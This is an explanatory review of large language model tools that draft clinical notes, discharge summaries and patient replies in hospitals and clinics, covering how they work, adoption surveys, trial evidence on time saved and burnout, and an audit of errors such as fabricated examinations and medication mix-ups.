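# Using large language models to reduce clinical workload: oversight, responsibility and the risk of shortcuts in hospitals

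## What work do these tools take over, and how?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, and can then write, condense and rephrase text on request. Hospitals and clinics use these models to draft consultation notes, summaries of hospital stays, letters and replies to patients. The text remains a draft until a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other professional who treats the patient) approves it. This approval, called the sign-off, sends the text to its recipient or adds it to the electronic record, the computer system in which a hospital keeps its notes, results, prescriptions and letters.

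### What doctors write, and who reads it

Estimates of how much time clinicians spend on paperwork depend on what is counted. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* reports that clinicians spend up to half of a shift at a computer and up to half of that time documenting, so writing would fill at most a quarter of the shift. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) repeats a much higher estimate of nearly two hours of documentation for every hour with patients. That ratio comes from a 2016 paper by Sinsky and colleagues, who timed doctors in four outpatient specialties and counted all their record and desk work, not just writing. It is probably too high for writing time alone, but not far from the half-shift estimate for computer time.

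Doctors used to record a diagnosis only in the note, but now they also enter it in a separate field of the electronic record, as Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel point out in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*. At their hospital, the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, emergency doctors spend an average of 20 minutes per patient reading the documents already on file. In Britain, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, surveyed more than 4,600 of them for a report announced in *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026). At least once a week, 41% found it hard to give the care they would like, and bureaucracy was among the common reasons, along with short staffing and heavy workloads.

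The documents differ in purpose, and especially in how much their readers already know. A visit note records what the patient reported, what the doctor found and what the doctor plans to do. Many notes follow the SOAP order: Subjective, Objective, Assessment, Plan. The usual reader is the next clinician to see the patient, often the same doctor months later, though a lawyer or regulator may read the note in a dispute. A discharge summary explains to a family doctor, who saw none of the hospital stay, why the patient came in, what the team did, which medicines changed and what somebody still has to do. A doctor writes a referral letter to ask another specialist for help, and that specialist uses it to decide how soon to see the patient. A portal message answers a question a patient typed into the hospital's website or app, so its reader may have no medical training. A clinical code is a short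 standard label for a diagnosis or procedure, which billing departments, statisticians and software use in place of the prose.

Clinicians rely on the discharge summary more heavily, relative to its length, than on any other document. When Griot and colleagues had to limit how many outside documents their software would read, they assumed, as many busy doctors do, that a discharge letter contains everything a clinician needs to understand the patient's history.

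### From conversation to note

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. British official documents call it ambient voice technology, or AVT. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, set out its workings in five steps:

1. A microphone picks up the conversation between clinician and patient.
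2. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript that marks who spoke.
3. A language model writes a draft note from the transcript, sometimes with background from the electronic record. It usually fills a template with fixed headings.
4. The clinician reads the draft, edits it and approves it.
5. The approved note goes into the electronic record.

A draft note of a 15-minute consultation appears in about a minute. But O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison of products in which clinicians needed four to seven steps to sign in and start the software, and with most products they had to copy and paste the note into the record.

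A transcript only has to record what people said accurately, but even that is difficult. In a test on dictated orthodontic records, one speech recogniser turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into a minimum of ten minutes. Recognisers also tend to miss or mishear "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's whole answer to a question. A model that summarises the conversation in a note has to decide what matters and what to leave out, which O'Kane and colleagues rightly describe as a matter of judgement. Doctors used to make those decisions themselves as they typed.

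The template does some of this judging too. Verma, Bains and colleagues, in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, wrote instructions for a model that had to turn transcripts of simulated ward rounds into daily notes. Their first version lost parts of the treatment plan. They told the model to review the transcript thoroughly, and when details of the plan still went missing they added a compulsory section for orders and medications, which they later split into new and discontinued ones. A fact was more likely to reach the note once the note had a place for it. (The models they took into the final tests were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced.)

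That work also shows how a hospital ward differs from a clinic. In a clinic, one clinician usually talks to one patient behind a closed door, whereas on an intensive care round the senior doctor, trainees, nurses, pharmacists and respiratory therapists talk in an open area, interrupt each other, and may have another team talking next to them. Verma and colleagues used transcripts that people had already reviewed, so their results are evidence about the summarising but provide little evidence on whether a microphone could capture these conversations clearly enough.

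Products differ in what they do with the recording afterwards. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects privacy, but it also means nobody can later check the note against what the patient said.

### From record to summary

Drafting from the record involves no microphone. The source is whatever the electronic record already holds on the patient, which may be hundreds of documents, so software has to choose among them before the model starts. Griot and colleagues describe one such system in detail. It is a chatbot inside Epic, the electronic record that their hospital uses, and it runs Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, on the hospital's own servers. When a doctor types a request, the following happens:

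1. The software collects basic facts: the date, the doctor's name and role, the patient's age and sex, and the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and vaccinations, each with the date on which somebody recorded it.
2. It lists the signed documents in order of date and drops those addressed to the patient or with little information in them.
3. It takes up to 20 of the remaining documents and stops at 50,000 characters, roughly 8,000 words.
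4. From other care providers in the Brussels network it considers only discharge letters, consultation reports and imaging reports, and keeps the ten most recent.
5. The model receives the selected material with the doctor's request and writes an answer, a summary or a draft note.

The doctor then edits the text and signs it, as with a scribe. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, summarising, looking things up and drafting notes made up more than 70% of use. After the hospital opened the system to everyone, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. Griot and colleagues deliberately did not measure time saved or effects on patients, so these numbers are evidence only that doctors will use such a tool.

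How the software selects documents for the model deserves more attention than it usually gets. If a patient has 300 documents on file and the software passes on 20, the model can summarise those 20 accurately and still omit the one fact that mattered. A doctor who checks the draft only against the selected passages won't notice the omission. The software also reads documents that clinicians have signed, so a mistake that gets through sign-off today can become source material for a summary next month.

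Some tools do only one job of this kind. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London is piloting software that drafts discharge summaries, in the hope of getting patients home sooner and freeing beds. Senior doctors have warned that the software could lose clinically relevant information (*AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn*, 2026).

Reply drafting and code suggestion are variants of the same process, in which the model produces a draft and a person approves it. For a reply, the model works from the patient's message, usually with extracts from the record, and once signed off, the reply goes straight to the patient. For codes, the model reads the chart and suggests labels, which a clinician or professional coder confirms. A scribe can use a single recording to produce a note, a letter to the patient, a referral and suggested codes, so one misheard word can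 appear in all four.

### Four kinds of error

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, sorted the mistakes two commercial AI scribes made into four classes. For example, a woman might see her doctor about a painful left knee and mention that she stopped her blood pressure tablets on Monday.

- Omission: the draft leaves out key information. It has nothing about the tablets.
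- Addition: the draft contains something inappropriate that the model put in. It records normal heart sounds, though the doctor never listened to her heart.
- Wrong output: the draft gets something incorrect. The pain is now in the right knee.
- Irrelevant or misplaced text: the content is accurate but does not belong there. The assessment opens with two sentences on her trouble finding a parking space.

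Omissions were the most common class of error in both products. A "fabrication", which many papers call a hallucination, is a statement that the source does not support. Fabrications can fall into more than one of these classes. The heart sounds are a fabrication, and the right knee arguably is too.

Other auditors classify errors differently. Verma and colleagues used omission, commission (something in the note that was not in the transcript) and partial error, and the wrong knee would probably count as a partial error. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a survey form that covers accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. A figure for "errors per note" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scheme the auditors used, and figures from different schemes should not be compared directly.

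### Responsibility and shortcuts

People who defend these tools often point out that the doctor remains responsible, which can mean three things. Felt responsibility is a clinician's sense of being answerable for what happens to a particular patient. Professional responsibility is a duty to the regulator and the profession, which require, among other things, clear records made at the time. A doctor who neglects this duty can lose the right to practise. Legal responsibility, or liability, is the duty to compensate for harm, and it can fall on someone who had little control over the cause.

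A person can have one of the three without the others. For example, a junior doctor on a Friday evening may sign the discharge summary of a patient whom a colleague treated all week. The junior may feel very little responsibility for a patient they never met, but they still have the full professional duty because they signed the summary. If the summary causes harm, the hospital may have to pay compensation.

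In June 2025, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, wrote to general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) about AI scribes and told them not to use products that fall short of its standards. The letter repeated that legal liability sits with the individual user or the practice, as Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues recount in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (2026). Critics in BMJ Group's *A paper-free NHS remains a distant reality, suggests BMJ analysis* doubt that a human in the loop is a robust safety mechanism, and say it may shift accountability from the makers of the tools to the clinicians who use them. Telling doctors they are liable won't necessarily make them care more about the fortieth draft of the day.

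A shortcut is a test, safeguard or step that a designer, hospital or user leaves out to save time or money. The term is neutral here, because some steps are a waste of effort. A designer might test a tool only on clear speech in quiet rooms, a hospital might buy it without running its own trial, and a doctor might sign its notes without reading them. Official policy can make shortcuts tempting. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last updated in January 2026, directs hospitals to deploy the technology "at pace" and gives them a register of suppliers. The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their entries are complete. It states that it endorses none of them. A hospital that treated registration as proof of safety would be skipping a check that nobody else has done for it.

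### How widely hospitals and clinics use them

The best national figures come from the United States. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses survey answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. It reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, up from 32% the year before. The American Medical Association asked individual doctors similar questions in January and February 2026 and published the answers in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026).

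| Use | US hospitals, 2025 | US doctors, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of visits | 73% (ambient scribes) | 28% (with charts and billing codes) |
| Suggested billing codes | 45% | included above |
| Replies to portal messages | 42% | 19% |
| Discharge documents | 34% (summaries for patients) | 30% (instructions, with care plans and progress notes) |
| Summaries of the chart | 33% for nursing handoff, 26% for transfer of care | 28% |

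The columns differ because the surveys measured different things. In the hospital survey, one well-informed person answered for each hospital, and a hospital counted as a user even if only a single clinic was trying out a scribe. The AMA asked doctors about their own practice, and only 24% of them worked in hospitals. Customer data from Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic records, support the hospital figure. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* found that, of an estimated 2,784 hospitals using Epic's system, 62.6% belonged by June 2025 to an organisation that had installed an ambient scribe or was installing one.

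British figures are less reliable. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs were using a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care* puts the share at 14% of 1,003 GPs in August 2025. The two teams found their doctors in different ways, which probably explains much of the gap, and the true figure could lie anywhere between. For hospital doctors, the Royal College of Physicians (RCP) emailed 18,808 members in June 2025. Of the 317 who answered the relevant question, 29% reported ambient scribes for outpatient letters or notes in their organisation, and fewer than 23 reported a language model inside the electronic record. Use has probably grown since then. By February 2026, Shand and Morris were describing scribes spreading through English outpatient clinics and emergency departments (*Ambient voice technology in health care*, 2026).

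Many clinicians use tools that their hospital or practice did not buy. Of the current scribe users surveyed by Derksen and colleagues, 63% had chosen theirs on a colleague's recommendation and 26% used one their practice had commissioned (respondents could give more than one reason). In the RCP's survey, 21% of the 305 doctors who answered a question about their own tools were using a personal ambient scribe.

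## How much time and strain do they save?

The best evidence on time comes from two randomised trials and one large cohort study, all in American outpatient clinics. Their estimates of the documentation time saved range from none to about 22 minutes per working day. Clinicians' self-reported exhaustion improved more consistently than their logged time.

### Two trials and a cohort

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025, and its main measure was the time a doctor spent writing each note.

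Physicians using Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. That is 41 seconds faster, but the control group, which had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster. The reduction attributable to Nabla is therefore about 23 seconds a note, or just under eight minutes on a day with 20 patients. Lukac and colleagues estimated this reduction at 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. Their estimate for DAX was 1.7%, which was not distinguishable from zero.

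Majid Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin ran the second trial between August 2024 and March 2025, with 66 clinicians and a scribe called Abridge. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the clinicians got the scribe but started in three randomly assigned waves of 22, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Clinicians spent 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less per day on notes with the scribe (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.55 hours), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

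The trial found a 30-minute reduction in work outside working hours, but the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations. UW Health's own press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, instead presents the 30 minutes as the saving in documentation time.

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) pooled logs from five academic health systems that introduced the AI scribes Ambience, DAX Copilot or Abridge between June 2023 and August 2025. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 colleagues who did not. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the colleagues from the change among the adopters to cancel out anything that affected both groups equally. For every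 eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (a 10% reduction) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall (3%).

The averages conceal large differences between groups:

| Clinicians (number with a scribe) | Documentation, minutes per 8 hours | Work outside hours, minutes per 8 hours | Visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,809) | −16.0 | no clear change | +0.49 |
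| Primary care (509) | −26.9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Medical specialties (1,080) | −12.5 | no clear change | +0.67 |
| Surgical specialties (220) | −7.0 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Senior doctors and fellows (1,574) | −13.3 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants (198) | −27.6 | −19.7 | +1.94 |
| Residents, i.e. doctors in training (37) | −94.4 | −89.9 | +2.56 |
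| Used the scribe in at least half of visits (577) | −27.3 | no clear change | +1.02 |

The figures for residents come from 37 people and are hard to trust as reported. The result for nurse practitioners and physician assistants looks more reliable because a separate study at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia supports it. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that staff in these roles saved 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians.

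At four of the five sites in the cohort, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. The method accounts for fixed differences between keen and reluctant doctors, but not for a doctor who signs up in the same month that they resolve to get on top of their paperwork, which could inflate the estimated savings. Rotenstein and colleagues also counted everyone with access as an adopter, including people who hardly ever used the scribe, which biases the estimate downward.

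### How often doctors switch it on

Many clinicians who have an AI scribe use it in fewer than half of their visits. In the Lukac trial, physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. In the cohort, only 32% of adopters used their scribe in at least half of their visits.

Nabla saved an average of 23 seconds per note, but doctors used it in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds on each. Studies of individual consultations report similar figures. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports 72.6 seconds less documentation per patient, a 28% reduction. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, in which observers timed family doctors continuously rather than relying on logs, reports a saving of 42.7 seconds. A reasonable guess is that a scribe saves about a minute on a note when the doctor chooses to use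 it.

It is much less certain that the scribe would save a minute on each of the other notes, since doctors presumably choose the visits where they expect it to help. In the emergency department study, the projected saving is about 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift if a doctor uses the scribe for all 20 patients. Actual use can be far lower. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that in an academic emergency department that Preiksaitis and colleagues studied, doctors used a scribe in 11.2% of eligible encounters, and the top 10% of users accounted for 70.5% of those. At that rate of use, the projected saving would be less than three minutes per shift.

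Savings are much larger in simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, time spent on documentation in simulated primary care visits fell by 69.1% with an AI scribe, and its share of the visit fell from 36.3% to 11.2%. But the visits did not become significantly shorter.

The time saved also depends on how the clinician worked before. Morey and colleagues, whose pilot the emergency medicine review also covers, compared the AI scribe Abridge with human scribes, who follow the doctor and type the notes. Doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes per adult patient with Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A hospital that replaces human scribes with software may save money, but on this evidence its doctors will spend more time on notes.

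### Inside hospitals, and the trouble with before and after

Evidence from hospital wards is thinner. Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) summarises a September 2026 study that followed clinicians from several professions and hospital sites before and after they began using a scribe. It reports a lower documentation burden. The study is useful because nearly all others on scribes come from clinics and emergency departments, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the scribe's effect from those of other changes in the same period.

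The Lukac trial illustrates how large this error can be. Without its control group, Nabla would have appeared to save 41 seconds instead of 23. The same thing happened in a larger study covered by *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*. Time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter among 3,442 physicians with an AI scribe, but it also fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among those without one. In both cases, around half or more of the apparent saving had little to do with the scribe.

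Figures from hospitals' own announcements deserve even more caution. Metro South Health, a public hospital service in Queensland, Australia, tested a scribe called Heidi in 2025 and credits it with saving doctors an average of 59 minutes a day. Metro South doesn't explain how it measured this. The figure is nearly three times the Wisconsin result and almost four times the cohort's.

*Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies that found a pooled reduction in documentation workload of 0.71 standard deviations, which would normally count as a fairly large effect. But most of the studies were of low quality and their results varied a great deal, so the randomised trials are a better guide to what a hospital should expect.

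### When does a draft cost more than it saves?

A draft saves time only if the clinician can read, check and correct it faster than they could have written the text. As a formula:

*Net saving = W − (R + V + C)*

*W* is the time to write the text without help, *R* the time to read the draft, *V* the time to verify doubtful points against the record or transcript, and *C* the time to correct mistakes.

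Suppose a doctor takes 270 seconds to write a note, as the Nabla group did at the start. The other numbers here are assumptions. A language model's draft of the note has 300 words, and the doctor reads 240 words a minute, so reading it takes 75 seconds. The doctor then looks up two doubtful facts and corrects three mistakes, at 20 seconds each. The total is 75 + 40 + 60 = 175 seconds, so the draft saves 95 seconds.

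In this example, reading and looking things up take 115 seconds however good the draft is, which leaves 155 seconds for corrections. A doctor who makes seven corrections still saves 15 seconds, but with eight, using the draft takes five seconds longer than writing the note from scratch.

The trials tested products from 2024 and early 2025. Their successors probably make fewer mistakes, but this mainly reduces *C*. Even a flawless draft saves only 155 seconds in the example, because the doctor doesn't know it is flawless and still has to read it. The doctor can save more only by reading less. Signing without reading saves the full 270 seconds, and the time logs would record this as the tool's best result. The time savings above therefore don't show how much of the gain came from quicker writing and how much from skipped checking.

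Checking a scribe's draft against the full transcript would take longer than the time the scribe saves. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a 15-minute consultation produces a transcript of about 2,250 words, which takes more than nine minutes to read, twice as long as writing the note. A scribe therefore saves time only because the doctor checks most of the draft from memory. This is reasonable a minute after the patient has left, less so at the end of the day, and impossible for a summary of events the doctor never witnessed.

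Hospitals can also save clinicians time by giving some of the work to someone else. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, combined AI drafts with a virtual scribe, a person who works on the notes remotely. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes a study of this arrangement among primary care clinicians from July to December 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham's hybrid ambient approach pays off* reports that after 50 days, clinicians spent 41% less time in the record outside standard hours, and 66% fewer notes were still incomplete two days after the visit. These results are far better than the cohort's for scribes without a human assistant, but the study was retrospective, not a randomised trial. The hospital also has to pay the assistant, whose time isn't recorded in the clinician's log.

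The formula also leaves out the time later readers spend on the notes. The observed family doctors produced longer notes with the scribe, containing more signs and plans but fewer symptoms. Someone has to read the extra text at the next visit, so a hospital that counts only the time spent writing will overstate the time saved.

### Drafted replies to patients

Time is harder to save on replies to portal messages, because many are only a few sentences long and quick to write. The early pilots found no time saving. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies. In one, Garcia and colleagues gave 162 clinicians drafts from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The clinicians used 20% of the drafts, and the time they spent reading, writing and acting on messages did not change. In another, Tai-Seale and colleagues compared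 physicians who had GPT-4 drafts with physicians who didn't. Those with drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and sent longer replies.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The staff used drafts 19.4% of the time. Rewriting the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. Replies went out 6.76% sooner, although staff needed slightly more steps in the inbox to send them. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

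These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much time each used draft must save for staff to break even. Take 1,000 messages, of which staff answer 200. If 19.4% refers to answered messages, which is the natural reading, staff use about 39 drafts and reject about 161. The other 800 drafts are for messages that needed no answer. Suppose staff glance at each unused draft for three seconds. If they look only at drafts for messages they answer, each used draft must save at least 12 seconds to make up for the time spent on rejected ones. If they also look at the other 800, each must save 74 seconds, which may be longer than it would take to write a short reply from scratch. Designers could avoid most of this lost time by producing drafts only on request, or only for messages likely to need an answer.

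In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth College presented the largest analysis so far, covering 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They built a tool to compare clinicians' replies with drafts from the hospital portal and from models including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and lacked follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medicine might require a change in diet, but the physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant.

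Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, goes somewhat beyond this evidence. The researchers measured how much editing a draft would need, but not yet how long the editing takes, which they plan to measure next. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues tell him that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a physician who has to edit 75% of a draft may lose time, and he guesses that the share must fall below 30% before the benefit becomes substantial.

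Burdick's guesses fit the formula fairly well. If reading a draft takes a quarter as long as writing the reply, and rewriting part of it takes a proportional share of the writing time, the draft saves 45% of the time when the physician rewrites 30% of it and none when they rewrite 75%. If editing someone else's sentence takes one and a half times as long as writing a new one, the break-even point drops to 50%. The Dartmouth team also trained models on the way individual physicians write, which reduced the editing by 26%. Some drafts that would otherwise take longer than writing from scratch would then save time, provided clinicians still notice the remaining mistakes.

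### Why burnout can fall when logged time barely moves

Burnout is a state of exhaustion and detachment caused by work, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. In the Lukac trial, physicians with DAX improved by 2.83 points relative to the control group on a scale from 10 to 50 covering burnout, stress and working conditions. Those with Nabla improved by a similar 2.69 points, even though only Nabla saved a measurable amount of time. In Wisconsin, a combined score for exhaustion and detachment fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale, while professional fulfilment hardly changed.

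So saved time does not seem to be the main reason for the reduction in strain. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the cohort study, similarly calls the modest time savings "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

A plausible alternative explanation is that scribes let doctors leave some of the remembering until they see the draft. Without a scribe, a doctor has to listen, examine, think and remember what to write down all at once. Correcting a page may take as long as writing it and still be less tiring. The evidence from replies supports this, because the clinicians in Garcia's pilot spent the same time on messages but reported a lower task load and less exhaustion. In another pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 72% of the clinicians surveyed believed that drafts could reduce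 their mental load, but only 41% believed they could cut time in the inbox.

The largest effects come from a survey without a control group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) surveyed volunteers at six American health systems in 2024, before and after 30 days with a scribe. Among the 263 people analysed, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. On ten-point scales, the mental load of writing notes improved by 2.64 points and general burnout by only 0.47, as one would expect if the scribe relieves one chore. Of the 451 clinicians who enrolled, 179 did not complete both surveys. If those who disliked the tool were more likely to drop out, the results overstate the benefit. Volunteers may also sign up when work is at its worst and feel better a month later anyway.

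Randomisation solves that last problem, but everyone in these trials still knew whether they had a scribe, and many had presumably wanted one. Those who got one may have felt better for a while because their employer had done something about the paperwork. The Wisconsin result depends on unblinded questionnaires over 24 weeks, so Joel Gordon of UW Health went too far in saying that such a trial "provides indisputable data".

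Still, asking people is the right way to find out whether they are exhausted, and an improvement that appears in two randomised trials with three different products is probably real. Its size and duration are less certain. Unblinded self-reports are much weaker evidence of minutes saved, which can be measured directly from the logs. Researchers could learn more by tracking resignations, sick leave and cuts in working hours over a year or two. PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (March 2025) rated the evidence on burnout as positive and the evidence on time saved as mixed, and said it was too early to judge whether fewer clinicians leave.

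### Where the saved minutes go

In the cohort, documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes, but total time in the record fell by only 13.4. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent the difference on other work such as checking notes, answering messages and reviewing results. They did not measure this, and the gap is small enough that it could be partly noise.

There is only weak evidence that large language models reduce doctors' after-hours work, as many doctors hope they will. In the cohort, work outside hours fell by 3.1 minutes, with a confidence interval that included zero. Some alternative analyses found a significant reduction, so a small benefit is possible. At Jefferson Health, after-hours work fell by "up to" 16.6%, but a hospital can infer little about the typical clinician from that figure. Judging by the cohort, nurse practitioners and physician assistants are the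 most likely to get home earlier.

Scribes have not increased patient visits by much either. The cohort's extra 0.49 visits a week are an increase of 1.7%, worth about $167 a month per clinician at the rates of Medicare, the American public insurer for older people. A clinician with three eight-hour clinic days a week would save about 48 minutes of documentation, and half an extra 20-minute visit would take up 10 of those minutes. In a New Zealand emergency department pilot, some trainee doctors and nurse practitioners saw three or four more patients per shift, according to one of its organisers in eHealthNews.nz, but this is an impression from a pilot with only ten staff.

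The remaining possibility is that the time saved goes to more care within the same appointment. Observers in the general practice study found that documentation took less time while consultations stayed the same length, so the seconds saved must have gone to something else during the consultation. But neither patients nor doctors noticed better communication. At Metro South Health, more than 70% of patients felt that their clinician spent more time with them and listened more, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the scribe was the reason.

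How clinicians use the time saved also depends on managers. None of the five health systems in the cohort required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe. A hospital that did might get more visits, but its doctors would also have to check more drafts each day, and it couldn't assume the same improvement in burnout.

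## What do AI scribes get wrong?

In the most detailed recent audit, about one draft note in three contained a clear error, often about allergies, medicines or an examination that never took place. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which they call A, B and C. They collected the notes in June and August 2026, mostly in August, so the results describe recent products. Many other published error rates come from models of 2023 or 2024.

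### How the audit counted errors

Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and 40 were scripts that the team wrote. Scribe A worked from transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, using two templates. Scribes B and C listened to audio and produced one note each. The resulting 565 notes went through three stages:

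1. Discovery: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript twelve times. In eleven of these passes it looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. Filtering: the same model rated their importance, and the 5,898 it rated medium or high went forward.
3. Verification: Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a supposed error if they could defensibly do so. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. This left 618 findings.

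At least one finding remained in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about six drafts with an error. Several passes often found the same mistake, so the 618 findings correspond to roughly 265 distinct errors, about 1.5 per affected note.

The scribes had no patient record to work from. In a hospital, a scribe connected to the electronic record would usually know the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding the findings about invented identities and dates, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%. The rate in real use could be lower still, because a record would help with other facts too. It could also be higher, because real consultations are longer and messier than these.

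The error rate also varied with the source of the consultations. Errors appeared in 43.4% of notes on the British recordings, 28.3% on the American visits and 17% on the team's own scripts, even though 30 of the 40 scripts contained deliberate traps. Without the scripts, the overall rate would have been 37%.

Because AI models both found and verified the errors, the checks by clinicians are important, but they were small. A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The doctor also reviewed nine possible errors that the models had rejected, and the independent clinician reviewed four. They judged all of them genuine. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when somebody points out an error. The authors have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for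 Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, but they published their instructions and verdicts, which few vendors do.

### Errors that could change care

The largest group of findings, 111 from 33 consultations, concerned allergies and medicines, and all three products made such errors. In one case the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but Scribe B's note included a prescription and nothing about allergies, so the next prescriber would have to ask again or guess. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the same question, and Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a heart attack, so a team that trusted the note might withhold it. Scribe C replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

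Scribes B and C also wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet Scribe C's note included an examination section describing the patient's rash. A colleague who believes a doctor has already seen the rash may not ask to look at it. Fox and colleagues found this type of error in ten consultations but couldn't calculate a rate because they didn't know how many of the 142 consultations were remote.

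The scribes sometimes recorded planned tests as completed. In one consultation, reception still had to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but Scribe C recorded it as already done. If everyone thinks the test is done, nobody books it, and a heart problem can go unnoticed. Scribe C also recorded a choice between two antibiotics as prescriptions for both, which could lead to a patient taking both.

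Scribe A left out the clinician's working diagnosis in 22 consultations. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note contained the advice but not the diagnosis. If the patient gets worse and sees someone else, the second doctor can't tell what the first one suspected. Only Scribe A made these errors, and it made them with both of its templates, so the format of its notes is probably the cause and the vendor may be able to fix it.

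One type of error didn't fit any category in the published schemes. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace. Scribe A recorded the spica as applied, and Scribe B made a similar mistake. Doctors often use this splint for a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, so a later reader might infer an injury that nobody suspected. All 11 findings of this type came from that one conversation, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

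The software also invented identities. It recorded a patient who gave his name as John Smith as a 32-year-old woman, and one whose name was inaudible as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A hospital's record would normally prevent this, but the fault is the same as in the aspirin case, where the software also filled a gap with something specific instead of marking it as unknown.

Some of the smaller groups contained errors that could matter just as much:

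| In the consultation | In the note | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The patient measured 37°C at home | 13.7°C, listed as an observed measurement | The value is impossible, and even the right one would wrongly look like a clinic reading |
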